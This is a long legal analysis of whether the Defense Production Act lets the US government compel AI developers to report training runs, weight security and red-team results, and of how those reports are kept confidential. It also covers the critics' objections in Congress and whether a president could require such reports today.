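Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote in 2021 that the DPA is not limited to military equipment and that its application to AI could be substantial. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes Biden's reporting duties as far more modest than Hegseth's threat. He thinks those duties make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, though this does not make every demand under the act lawful.

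On the other side, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that Title VII's provisions were meant to help run the act, not to confer expansive powers. They see the information power mainly as a way to find weak points in supply chains. However, they were arguing against a spring 2026 proposal to make developers give the government early access to new models for vetting. Handing over a model is a bigger demand than reporting on one, so their conclusion that the DPA is an unlikely basis for vetting does not settle whether it can support reporting requirements.

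Even Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The questions about protecting model weights are similar. She objects mainly to questions about general risks to society and to reports that have no clear use in defense.

No court appears to have ruled on the AI reporting duty. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit as of July 2024, and the later analyses by Mehra, Rozenshtein, and Ball and Frazier do not mention one. The companies that received the January 2024 survey had little reason to sue, because suing would have drawn attention to the safety tests they did not want to share. Trump then revoked the order before BIS could finish its rule, so a court would have little to decide unless the government demanded reports again.

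## How are reported data kept confidential?

A developer that answers a BIS survey gives the government information it would keep from competitors, such as where its computers are, how it protects its model weights and what went wrong in its tests. Congress addressed the risk of disclosure in one sentence, section 705(d), and BIS added four short paragraphs of regulation. Both strictly limit publication but leave officials much freer to share the answers within the government and act on them.

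### What section 705(d) protects

Subsection (d), as it stands in the U.S. Code, bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information "obtained under this section" if the president deems it confidential or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. A company that asks does not have to show that the information is sensitive.

Confidentiality protection depends on how the government got the information. Section 705(d) covers test results that a developer sends BIS in response to a survey, but not the same results shared under the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

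The president can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". Otherwise, anyone who willfully discloses it, for example by selling a developer's answers to a rival, commits a crime and could go to prison. The maximum penalty is the same as for willfully refusing to answer a survey. An official who loses the answers through carelessness probably could not be imprisoned.

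Under 15 CFR 702.3, BIS deems all survey answers confidential, so companies do not need to request confidentiality. They may still do so, although BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2015) that such a request was probably redundant. The blanket rule mostly helps third parties, such as a bank that a developer names as a customer, because only the person who supplies information can request confidentiality for it.

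BIS defined "confidential" by reference to section 705(d) to distinguish it from classified national security information, which requires a clearance to read and must be kept in approved storage. Neither the statute nor BIS's survey regulations impose those requirements on survey answers. For them to apply, BIS would have to classify an answer separately, under different rules.

### Does the Freedom of Information Act exempt the answers?

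The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Section 705(d) may not qualify as such a statute, although it appears to be one.

Congress narrowed Exemption 3 in 1976 because it thought agencies had too much discretion to keep secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, a statute now has to leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters to qualify.

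Two years later, a federal appeals court in Washington applied this test to a clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969 that was worded almost identically to section 705(d). Commerce had refused to release reports in which exporters disclosed requests to join foreign boycotts. Judge Robinson (1978), in *American Jewish Congress et al., Appellants, v. Juanita M. Kreps*, held that the clause did not meet the test. It gave the head of the agency discretion to release information if withholding it was contrary to the "national interest", a phrase too vague to count as a particular criterion. The clause also covered everything Commerce collected under the act, so Congress could not have had particular types of information in mind.

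BIS could try to distinguish section 705(d) on the ground that its exception refers to national defense. Robinson cited with approval a nuclear secrecy law that allows publication only if there is no undue risk to "the common defense and security". But the DPA defines national defense so broadly that the phrase gives officials little guidance, and section 705(d) applies to anything the government can obtain under a very broad power. BIS would probably lose this argument in Washington, where a requester can always sue.

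Commerce still relies on section 705(d), which it cited four times in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Reports*. But the Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), which lists the laws that courts have accepted, omits section 705(d). It does include the DPA's separate confidentiality rule for reviews of foreign investment. Section 705(d) may be missing only because no court has considered it.

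### A journalist asks for red-team results

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary AI company, has told BIS that its newest model gave testers useful help with making a pathogen. A journalist hears a rumor of this and asks BIS for the company's red-team results.

1. **The request.** BIS normally has 20 working days to respond. If it is considering release, it must first notify Larkspur and give the company a chance to object.
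2. **The refusal.** BIS withholds the results under Exemption 3, citing section 705(d), and under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The journalist appeals within Commerce, loses, and sues in Washington.
3. **Exemption 3.** The judge decides the question afresh, with the burden of proof on BIS. Following *Kreps*, she probably rejects this exemption.
4. **Exemption 4.** Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Larkspur has kept the results private, and 15 CFR 702.3 is such an assurance.
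5. **The outcome.** The judge most likely lets BIS withhold the results.

The journalist's best argument would be that a finding about pathogens is not "commercial". The same appeals court read that word broadly in 1983, when it treated safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial because the manufacturers needed the data to get approval to sell them. Larkspur needs no such approval, but a bad result could still drive customers away.

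The journalist might get part of the file. Developers often publish some of their test results when they release a model, and Larkspur could not claim confidentiality for anything it had already published. FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material.

If Larkspur's results qualify for Exemption 4, BIS has to withhold them, even though an agency can usually choose to release a record that falls under a FOIA exemption. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets and other confidential business information unless another law authorizes it, and courts read the act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4. An employee who violates the act can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. If BIS decided to release the results anyway, Larkspur could sue to stop it.

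Industry groups wanted more certainty. CCIA (2024) asked BIS to state in the rule that the reports would be exempt from FOIA, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar request. This would have made BIS's intent clear to companies, but an agency cannot create a FOIA exemption by regulation. Congress could provide that certainty by amending section 705(d) to leave less discretion. Under a 2009 law, the new wording would also have to cite Exemption 3 by name.

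#### If the DPA lapses

The export act in *Kreps* had lapsed for almost nine months before the ruling. Robinson left open the "thorny question" of whether information protected by a statute when companies submitted it loses that protection when the statute lapses. The question matters again because most of the DPA, including section 705, will soon expire unless Congress extends it.

In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM*, a later export-license case decided by Judge Rogers (2003), the court let Commerce withhold license applications even though the export act had lapsed again. That gives companies some reassurance, but the president had kept the export rules in force under an emergency statute, and he might not do the same for the DPA.

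If the Defense Production Act lapses, section 706 still allows the government to prosecute offenses committed before the lapse. A leak after the lapse would be harder to prosecute under section 705(d), but the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act do not expire.

### Sharing the answers within the government

Section 705(d) bars officials from disclosing companies' answers but does not define disclosure. Its history suggests that it allows sharing between agencies. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of data from the Korean War price controls "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed that paragraph in 1992, and the general rule has never mentioned other agencies. A company could still argue that giving its answers to another department is disclosure in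 the ordinary sense of the word.

BIS's practice supports the government's reading. Other agencies commission most of the surveys and help choose the recipients, which would make little sense if they could not use what BIS learned. BIS also wanted the AI reports partly to decide which models were secure enough for defense products, and it could hardly do that without the Pentagon. The survey regulations do not limit which agencies may see the answers or what they may do with them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information* (2024), a separate section for another BIS program, ties confidentiality to export control rules and FOIA exemptions.

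#### Congress

FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the appeals court in Washington let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, although a statute barred the commission from making trade secrets public. An AI developer would have a somewhat better argument, because section 705(d) forbids disclosure as well as publication. But BIS would still find it hard to refuse a committee that subpoenaed the answers. If a member then read them aloud in the House, the Constitution would protect that member from prosecution.

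#### Enforcement and trade cases

Section 705, unlike the census law, does not restrict officials to using people's answers for statistics, and BIS has already used survey answers about uranium in a tariff investigation. BIS also enforces export controls, so a developer that listed its foreign customers could give the agency the first evidence of an illegal sale. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The main practical protection is that the government could not file the answers in open court without a determination that keeping them secret was contrary to the national defense. Otherwise, it would have to ask the judge to seal them.

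The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can promise to limit how it uses the data it collects. For its survey of drug ingredient makers, it said companies' forecasts were for "aggregate, statistical purposes" and also gave an assurance about government funding. The proposed rule contains no comparable promise to AI developers. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the rule would only let BIS collect data, but that the government's analysis could affect later policy. It suggested that companies might want to review their own security and testing before BIS's questions arrived.

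#### The exception for national defense

The president's power to lift confidentiality has been delegated to a single official, BIS's Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Neither section 705(d) nor the survey regulations require the Under Secretary to notify the company first, weigh the harm to its business or limit who receives the information.

This power to disclose could be useful in an emergency. If Larkspur's tests showed that its model could break into the software that runs water systems, the Under Secretary could decide that utilities needed to know. But an administration in a dispute with a developer could also publish embarrassing test results, arguing that military customers ought to see them. Such a determination would probably satisfy the Trade Secrets Act too, since that act permits disclosures that another law authorizes. The company could ask a court to review the decision,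 but it might not learn of the decision until after the results were published.

### Storage and theft

A collection of these reports would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service because it would show where the leading developers had their clusters, what they planned to train and how they protected their weights. Criminal penalties for officials do not protect the reports from outside hackers, and the proposed rule set no security standards. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

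BIS proposed that companies email their quarterly notices. It would give instructions for the more detailed answers later, so it might have chosen a safer method for those. But even a notice could reveal a training run that a developer had not announced, and in 2023 hackers linked to China had broken into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

SIIA (2024) made the most detailed proposals. It wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, control who could see them and make them hard to copy out. It objected to the common habit of emailing an encrypted attachment and then sending the password in another email, since anyone who gets into the inbox has both. It suggested as a possible model the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) online portal, where software suppliers certify that they follow secure practices. The Center for AI Policy recommended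 an encrypted file-sharing platform.

Either would be better than email, but a portal can still be breached. In January 2024, an intruder got into a different CISA portal, where chemical plants had filed security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken the data, but it had to warn the companies that this was possible.

The safest data are those the government never collects, and both SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to limit its requests on that ground. MIRI did not want secrecy to become an excuse for thin reporting. It proposed three tiers:

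- **Highest:** information that could help others build powerful systems or steal them, such as unpublished training methods, the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity.
- **Middle:** information for particular agencies or trusted partners, such as the results of dangerous capability tests.
- **Lowest:** general information that would do little harm if it became public.

MIRI compared the most sensitive training methods to weapons designs. It also wanted BIS to ask about many other subjects, including recent security incidents and the departure of employees who had access to secrets. The tiers would keep a thief who got into one part of the system from getting everything, but BIS would still have a much more valuable collection to guard.

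### What the chipmakers did in 2021

Commerce's request for information during the chip shortage provides the best evidence of how companies view confidentiality assurances. Among other things, the department asked manufacturers to name the three largest customers for each of their main products and estimate each customer's share of sales. Companies could mark their answers as confidential and file a separate public version.

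This did not satisfy the largest foreign manufacturers. Taiwan's TSMC said publicly that it would not hand over sensitive customer information, and the South Korean government raised its companies' concerns with Washington. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all answered by the deadline, but TSMC left out details about individual customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly did too.

The request was voluntary, so section 705(d) did not apply. The manufacturers might have trusted its criminal penalty more than a "confidential" label. But a ban on publication would not have addressed every concern. The manufacturers had promised their customers secrecy, and some Korean officials and commentators worried that the data would help American competitors even if they were never published.

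A compulsory survey solves part of this problem because it overrides private confidentiality agreements. A developer asked to volunteer its customers' names has to choose between annoying the government and breaking a contract, but one that receives a section 705 survey can tell its customers that it had no choice. It would still have to trust the government not to misuse the answers, and the telecommunications associations lacked that trust in 2011.

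### The cost of secrecy

If BIS keeps every answer secret, outsiders cannot use the reports to judge whether a model is safe. Researchers cannot check whether a developer's tests were sound, and rivals cannot learn of a reported flaw that their own models may share. The public cannot tell whether BIS read the reports or acted on them. By contrast, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release new models, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

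There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. Companies might also test less if they expected BIS to publish the results, especially because the order's interim wording required them to report only the tests they had run.

BIS usually handles this conflict by publishing totals, as it did for older-generation chips in 2024. Totals protect confidentiality less well when so few companies report. Suppose that only two developers report, and BIS announces that their planned training runs total 7 × 10^26 operations. A developer planning 3 × 10^26 could subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor was planning 4 × 10^26. With 15 companies this is harder, but one very large developer could still account for most of the total.

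BIS could publish other information with much less risk, such as how many companies reported, how many had to correct their answers, and which kinds of weakness appeared in more than one model. It could also publish the blank questionnaire, since section 705(d) protects only information the government obtains from others. Outside experts could then tell BIS if it was asking the wrong questions.

IAPS wanted to give independent evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies a role in the reporting process. BIS could ask them for information or advice, but it could not freely show them what companies had submitted. MIRI's lowest tier faces a similar obstacle. BIS could amend its regulation to stop deeming every answer confidential, but any company could then request confidentiality for everything it submitted. Without the company's consent, BIS could not publish even a harmless answer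 unless it found that keeping it secret was contrary to the national defense.

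## Who said the law was being stretched, and what was the reply?

Opposition to the reporting duties began within days of the order and came mostly from Republicans and free-market groups. On 3 November 2023, Gary Schmitt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the administration was "bending the law to fit its policy goals". Nicastro repeated this criticism to Congress in *Mission Critical* (2024). Senior Republicans in both chambers objected in December, and in February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

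The fullest public argument took place on 21 March 2024, at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). The chair, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, called the use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. All three organizations favor light regulation. The fourth witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, defended the order.

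In July 2024, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes left-wing ideas. The passage did not mention the DPA. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office.

The critics made four main charges. Some concern the DPA, while others would apply just as well to a reporting law passed by Congress.

### A production law without an emergency

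Mace asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She said the DPA was for securing critical goods in a war or national emergency, and the country was not at war. If AI was an emergency, she said, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". When Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked which materials or goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson replied, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

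Chilson's more serious argument was that the United States led the world in AI, so nothing threatened the supply, and that the White House seemed more worried about having too much AI than too little. Even in a shortage, he argued, asking companies about risks would not increase production. The attorneys general made a similar argument. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, they accepted that the president could order materials for military defense but not that he could supervise the development of a technology.

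The Institute for Law & AI was right to doubt the objection about emergencies, since section 705 does not require an emergency. It also does not require a study of what an industry can supply to increase that supply.

Burchett then asked whether anyone had used the DPA to extract information from companies before. "Not that I am aware of," Thierer said, and Chilson also knew of no case before the AI order. They were mistaken, since Commerce had been compelling companies to answer surveys for decades. Chilson's later claim was better supported. He called it unprecedented to use the DPA for what he saw as a regulatory purpose, to make a technology safer or more limited. Commerce had not asked for anything like red-team results in its earlier surveys.

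Mace was right that the proposed reporting rule had no end date, but section 705 does expire unless Congress renews it. Congress had kept renewing it, so a company could not have counted on its expiry to end the company's reporting.

At the hearing, Turner Lee said the administration had used the DPA to give the country "some push" so that it would not fall behind China. This was a weak defense, because section 705 lets the government collect information, not push an industry forward. In September, ten months after critics began objecting, BIS made the much better argument that defense manufacturers would need reliable models.

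The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, doubted that AI had much to do with national defense. NTU's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* noted that a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad was still unclaimed, and said that designing weapons of mass destruction was a long way beyond that. Later events weakened the argument. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard in July 2025, and seven months later the Defense Secretary was threatening to use the DPA to get Anthropic's technology on his terms. The argument was weak even when NTU made it, because not knowing whether the most advanced models can help with biological weapons or hacking is a reason to ask the companies that test them.

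### Going around Congress

Chilson told the subcommittee that Congress was considering 28 AI bills and that the DPA did not let the president "skip ahead" of Congress. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri called the order an "authoritarian move" and said the people who wrote it had probably never run for office. Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, who led the states' letter, said the administration could not "simply bypass congressional authority".

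Democrats replied that Biden had to act because Congress had not. Representative Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another has to. He noted that the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills. Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts agreed that congressional delay had forced Biden to take executive action.

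This reply fails as a legal argument. Urgency did not make Truman's seizure of the steel mills lawful either. Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, admitted that Congress needed to act on AI but rightly said that its slowness did not entitle the president to legislate in its place.

Connolly could have answered more simply that Congress had already acted when it passed section 705. A pending bill does not suspend a law already in force. Biden's authority to ask the AI questions depended on whether section 705 covered them, regardless of any pending bills, so the charge adds little to the dispute about the statute's wording.

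Mace also asked whether the same reasoning would let a president demand sensitive plans from companies in any new field of technology. Thierer and Huddleston said yes, and Chilson complained that the order contained no limiting principle. They were probably right about the power's breadth, but that breadth comes from the statute. Turner Lee gave the best answer at the hearing, replying that Congress could set limits if it wanted them.

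The administration could have done more to reassure Congress. Eight weeks after BIS sent its mandatory survey, Mace asked the witnesses whether anything had happened under the DPA part of the order. Chilson had heard only that some companies received a request in mid-December, and he did not know how they were supposed to report. Timmons asked whether a chief executive or board member could go to jail for refusing. Thierer said the attorneys general had also asked Commerce questions, and that he had seen no answers. Fox News quoted the states' letter as complaining of a "governmental black box", and that complaint was fair.

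### A first step toward licensing

At a House Energy and Commerce hearing on 13 December 2023, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the DPA provision "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported the exchange.

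Others made criticisms similar to McMorris Rodgers'. Huddleston said the order told innovators to ask permission first. The attorneys general accused Biden of giving Commerce a "gatekeeping function", and NTU warned of a "backdoor licensing regime".

The charge is wrong as a description of the order, because BIS could not have refused anyone permission. Some of the testimony also overstated what the order required. Huddleston said developers of high-risk AI products had to submit to government-run red-teaming, but they had to report the results of their own tests. Mace said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order's phrase was "on an ongoing basis", and BIS later proposed quarterly reporting.

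The White House had contributed to this confusion by announcing that the order's measures "will ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". Ensuring that would require a power to block releases, not just a duty to report test results, so a reader who took the announcement literally would have expected something like licensing.

Thierer's warning about "jawboning" is harder to answer. The term means informal pressure from officials who have no legal power to give an order. For example, if a developer reports a worrying test result a week before a launch, an official might call to ask whether the company is sure about the date. The company could lawfully ignore the call, but might hesitate to do so if it wants government contracts. SIIA's later complaint about BIS's focus on pausing suggests that the worry had some basis. Khan's answer covers BIS's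 formal powers but not this kind of pressure.

The attorneys general feared that officials would put political pressure on developers. In the passages that Fox News published, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models so that officials could "exert pressure to bend those AI models to the administration's liking". They expected officials to start with "disinformation". Mace had a similar concern and asked whether developers should have to hand over test results about politics or religion.

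Section 4.2 did not mention political content, and most of the testing subjects it listed, such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, had little to do with it. But when Mace asked Turner Lee whether the government should be the ultimate arbiter of disinformation, she said yes, as long as civil society and industry were involved, which did not help her side. BIS then proposed a category of "other information" on safety that was loose enough to sustain the suspicion. BIS could have answered the objection by publishing a fixed list of questions and promising not to ask about political views.

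The charge is more reasonable as a prediction that regulation would follow. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) told clients that the proposed rule restricted nothing by itself but would collect information that could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities. Governments often study an industry before regulating it, but officials would have needed a different statute to license AI models.

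### Slowing American companies down

Mace thought the reporting duties would scare away new developers or drive them abroad, and so help China. Mehra compared the order to tying one's shoelaces together at the start of a race. Chilson suggested that companies might deliberately keep their models below the threshold. Thierer pointed out that the order did not bind foreign competitors. He mentioned a planned Saudi investment of about $40 billion in AI and an open-source model from the United Arab Emirates that was 2.5 times the size of the largest American one.

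None of them estimated the cost. A rough calculation shows how much a company would save by staying small. Assume that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. A training run at the threshold would need

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $139 million. If reporting took a company ten times the 333 hours a year that BIS expected, at $500 an hour, the bill would be about $1.7 million, or 1.2 percent of the cost of a single run. A company that needed a larger model to keep up with its rivals would hardly give it up to save that much.

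When Timmons asked whether companies could avoid the DPA by developing their models overseas, Chilson said they "absolutely could". But the rule that BIS proposed six months later would have required a company formed under American law to report training runs at its foreign branches too. To avoid reporting, the company would have had to move the business itself abroad, not just its computers.

The attorneys general also claimed that the order would "further entrench large tech incumbents". Burlison, who had worked in health care software for 20 years, cited federal requirements for electronic medical records, which he said had shut down many suppliers and left something close to a duopoly. That can happen when every supplier has to meet the same standard, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers. But the AI reporting duty applied only above a very high threshold, so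 it fell on the incumbents and not on a start-up training a small model. The objection would have become stronger if the threshold had stayed fixed while large training runs became cheaper.

Turner Lee answered that the order would help innovation by giving companies more certainty and a common baseline. This is plausible for the parts about standards, but having to report test results does not help a company learn which results are acceptable. A better reply is that the reporting requirement affects few companies and costs them little.

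The industry's comments support that reply. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, wrote that it supported BIS's efforts to ensure dual-use foundation models were safe and reliable. It asked for changes to the details but did not dispute BIS's authority under the DPA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had sued President Clinton over his order on striker replacements and won, did not dispute that authority either. Trade associations sometimes save their legal objections for a lawsuit, so their silence doesn't prove they thought the rule was lawful. But they would probably have asked BIS to withdraw the rule if they had expected it to seriously harm their members.

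The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, told BIS that the rule abused a Korean War-era power, could stifle innovation and threatened proprietary business information.

The critics' best practical argument was that the reported information might not be secure. Mace quoted John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had warned that the reports would give a foreign adversary a "target list" for spying or attacks on American computing infrastructure. She then cited the hacking of Raimondo's email and asked whether Commerce could keep the data safe. Turner Lee said it could but didn't explain why.

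### Opposing the statute or opposing the reports

The damage from a theft of the reports, the cost to companies and the risk of political pressure would all be the same if Congress had required the reports in a new law. Only the charges about wartime powers and bypassing Congress are about the DPA itself. Most critics made both kinds of objection.

| Critic | Objected to using the DPA? | Objected to the reporting? | Position on a law from Congress |
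|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mike Rounds | Yes | Not in his public remarks | Preferred one |
| 20 attorneys general | Yes | Yes, as harmful to development and competition | Wanted bipartisan legislation on AI, but did not endorse reporting |
| Thierer and Chilson | Yes | Yes | Wanted Congress to decide, with a lighter approach |
| NTU | Yes | Yes | Wanted Congress to approve new uses of the DPA |
| Mehra | Yes, for general risks | Yes, as too burdensome | Doubted that it would solve the problem |
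| CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No | Only to its frequency and details | Did not ask for one |
| Center for Data Innovation | No | Mainly to the thresholds and the effect on open-source projects | Did not ask for one |

Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, came closest to accepting the reporting requirement while rejecting the DPA as its legal basis. In December 2023, after a Senate forum on AI and national security, he told reporters that his party did not doubt Biden's intentions, but "we'd like to do this with legislation". He also said people had to look at what the DPA was designed for.

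Mehra's position is less consistent. She would let the president use the DPA to require disclosures aimed at foreign threats, and also to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as attacks on defense networks. That demands much more than answering a questionnaire, since the government would be telling companies what to build. She therefore accepts that the DPA has some place in AI policy. To her credit, she applies her test to both parties, and she thinks Trump stretched the DPA when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

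She also does not expect legislation to settle the matter. Members of Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills but passed only a handful, mostly to promote research. She thinks that if they did pass a law on AI safety, they would give broad powers to an agency because they know little about the technology, and people would again worry about executive overreach.

The Center for Data Innovation disliked BIS's design for the reports but accepted that they would help the government understand American industrial capabilities in AI. This is close to the purpose Congress wrote into section 705 in 2003, so the Center had conceded an important part of BIS's legal case. The Center for AI Policy supported the reports but urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. An explicit law would have ended the argument about the DPA, and a new president could not have revoked it on his first day.

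### AI in the debate over renewing the DPA

The House Financial Services Committee, rather than Mace's subcommittee, is responsible for the DPA. One of its subcommittees had met on 12 March 2024, nine days before Mace's hearing, to discuss the renewal then due in September 2025. Americans for Prosperity noted that this was the House's first hearing on the DPA in over a decade. The Republican majority made its view clear in the hearing's title, "Mission Critical: Restoring National Security as the Focus of Defense Production Act Reauthorization". The subcommittee's chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri, entered into the record a letter from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation about the White House's "rampant abuse of emergency powers", including the DPA.

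Nicastro, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told the subcommittee that Title VII had attracted less scrutiny than the rest of the DPA, and he gave the criticism of the AI order only one sentence. The use he singled out for "acute criticism" was Biden's decision to let the Energy Department spend up to $250 million on clean energy manufacturing. That money came from Title III and did not involve section 705.

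Nicastro said that if Congress thought presidents had too much latitude, it could narrow the definition of national defense, require more notice, or tell officials how to use their powers. A narrower definition would be a clumsy remedy for AI reports, because it would also restrict what the government could buy and which orders it could prioritize, while leaving open whether safety reporting counts as an industry study. Congress could settle that question by adding a sentence to section 705.

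NTU wanted Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to approve new interpretations of the DPA. It also proposed that the president keep unilateral power for uses directly related to defense, and that newer uses expire quickly or need further action from Congress. That approval requirement might not have stopped the AI survey, because BIS presented it as another industrial base survey. Congress would first have had to decide who judges whether an interpretation is new.

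Lawmakers had worried about the DPA's reach long before it was applied to AI. In early 2001, the Clinton and Bush administrations used Title I to make natural gas suppliers sell to California utilities during an energy crisis. Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who had chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", but Congress kept renewing it.

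Trump had revoked the AI order by the time the House subcommittee returned to the subject on 12 June 2025. Levin again raised the possibility of a narrower definition of national defense, but his example of a disputed use was clean energy, and his written testimony did not mention AI. A Dailymotion recording of a Senate Banking Committee hearing that year opens with praise for the DPA as a "vital tool" that had served presidents of both parties. In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats on the House committee voted together for a renewal bill.

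Free-market criticism of the law has continued. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by Cato in October 2026, Grabow described the statute as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties use to subsidize favored industries. If Congress responded by limiting those subsidies, the president's power to demand information would remain as broad as before.

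## Could a president require AI reports under the same power today?

A president could probably send AI developers another compulsory survey today without asking Congress. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he withdrew an instruction to use section 705 but left the power in place. But the DPA has to be in force, and officials have to follow the steps that BIS took in January 2024, which the White House task force did not do when it demanded incident reports in October 2026.

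### What the revocation removed

After 20 January 2025, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had a presidential order to collect reports on training, model weights and red-team tests. On 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy. That left the quarterly reporting rule with no realistic prospect of taking effect.

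The rest of the legal basis predates Biden's order and did not depend on it. Congress gave the president the information power in 1950, Obama delegated it to agency heads in 2012, and BIS issued its survey regulations in 2015. BIS could have surveyed AI developers in 2024 without the order, which mainly specified what to ask and by when. If the Pentagon requested an AI survey today, as it requested the telecommunications survey in 2011, BIS could conduct it without any further action by the president.

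The answers BIS collected in 2024 also remain confidential despite the revocation, because section 705(d) protects information based on how the government obtained it.

Trump changed Obama's delegation twice in 2026, but only for energy. An order of 13 March let the Secretary of Energy use a Title I power over energy supplies that had belonged to the Secretary of Commerce alone. A second order, on 8 September, gave the Secretary of the Interior a share of that power and of two related ones. The White House's February order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026), dealt separately with Title I authority over phosphorus and weedkillers.

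None of these orders changed the paragraph that assigns industry analyses to Commerce or the one that delegates Title VII. The Title VII paragraph excludes a few authorities by name, including the review of foreign takeovers, but it does not exclude section 705.

To repeat the 2024 survey, BIS would need to define its scope and purpose, confirm that it could not get the data elsewhere, and display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. Checking for other data would take more work than it did in 2024 because California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Those summaries would not include where a company keeps its model weights or what it plans to train next, so BIS could still justify most of the questions. Requiring quarterly reports would take longer because BIS would have to propose a regulation again and allow at least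 30 days for comments.

### Is the statute in force?

As of 5 December 2026 it is, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress moves the date again.

Congress let most of the DPA lapse on 30 September 2025, then revived it in November through a funding law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), that law kept the DPA in force until 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 the annual defense authorization act extended it to 30 September 2026.

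The latest extension is a single sentence that changes the date in the DPA's sunset clause from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 and changes nothing else in the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). It was included in a bill that began as a renewal of an African trade law. The House took up a motion to accept the Senate's text unchanged, and Trump signed the bill the next day.

During the 2025 lapse, lawyers worried mostly about Title I. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone, explained that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Companies still had to perform their existing rated contracts and were still protected from lawsuits by customers whose orders they had delayed to do so. The note did not mention surveys, and it is less clear whether agencies could still require them.

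#### The two extra years

Section 705, as printed in the U.S. Code, gives the president the information-gathering power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Read on its own, that phrase would let the government keep demanding information until 11 December 2028 even if Congress let the DPA expire this month.

The sunset clause seems to prevent a president from requiring AI reports under section 705, the information-gathering power, today. The clause, *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, ends all of Title VII on the expiry date except three sections, which cover protection from liability, voluntary agreements among companies, and reviews of foreign takeovers. Section 705 is not one of the three. An editors' note under section 705 in the Code also refers readers to the sunset clause, although the note is not law.

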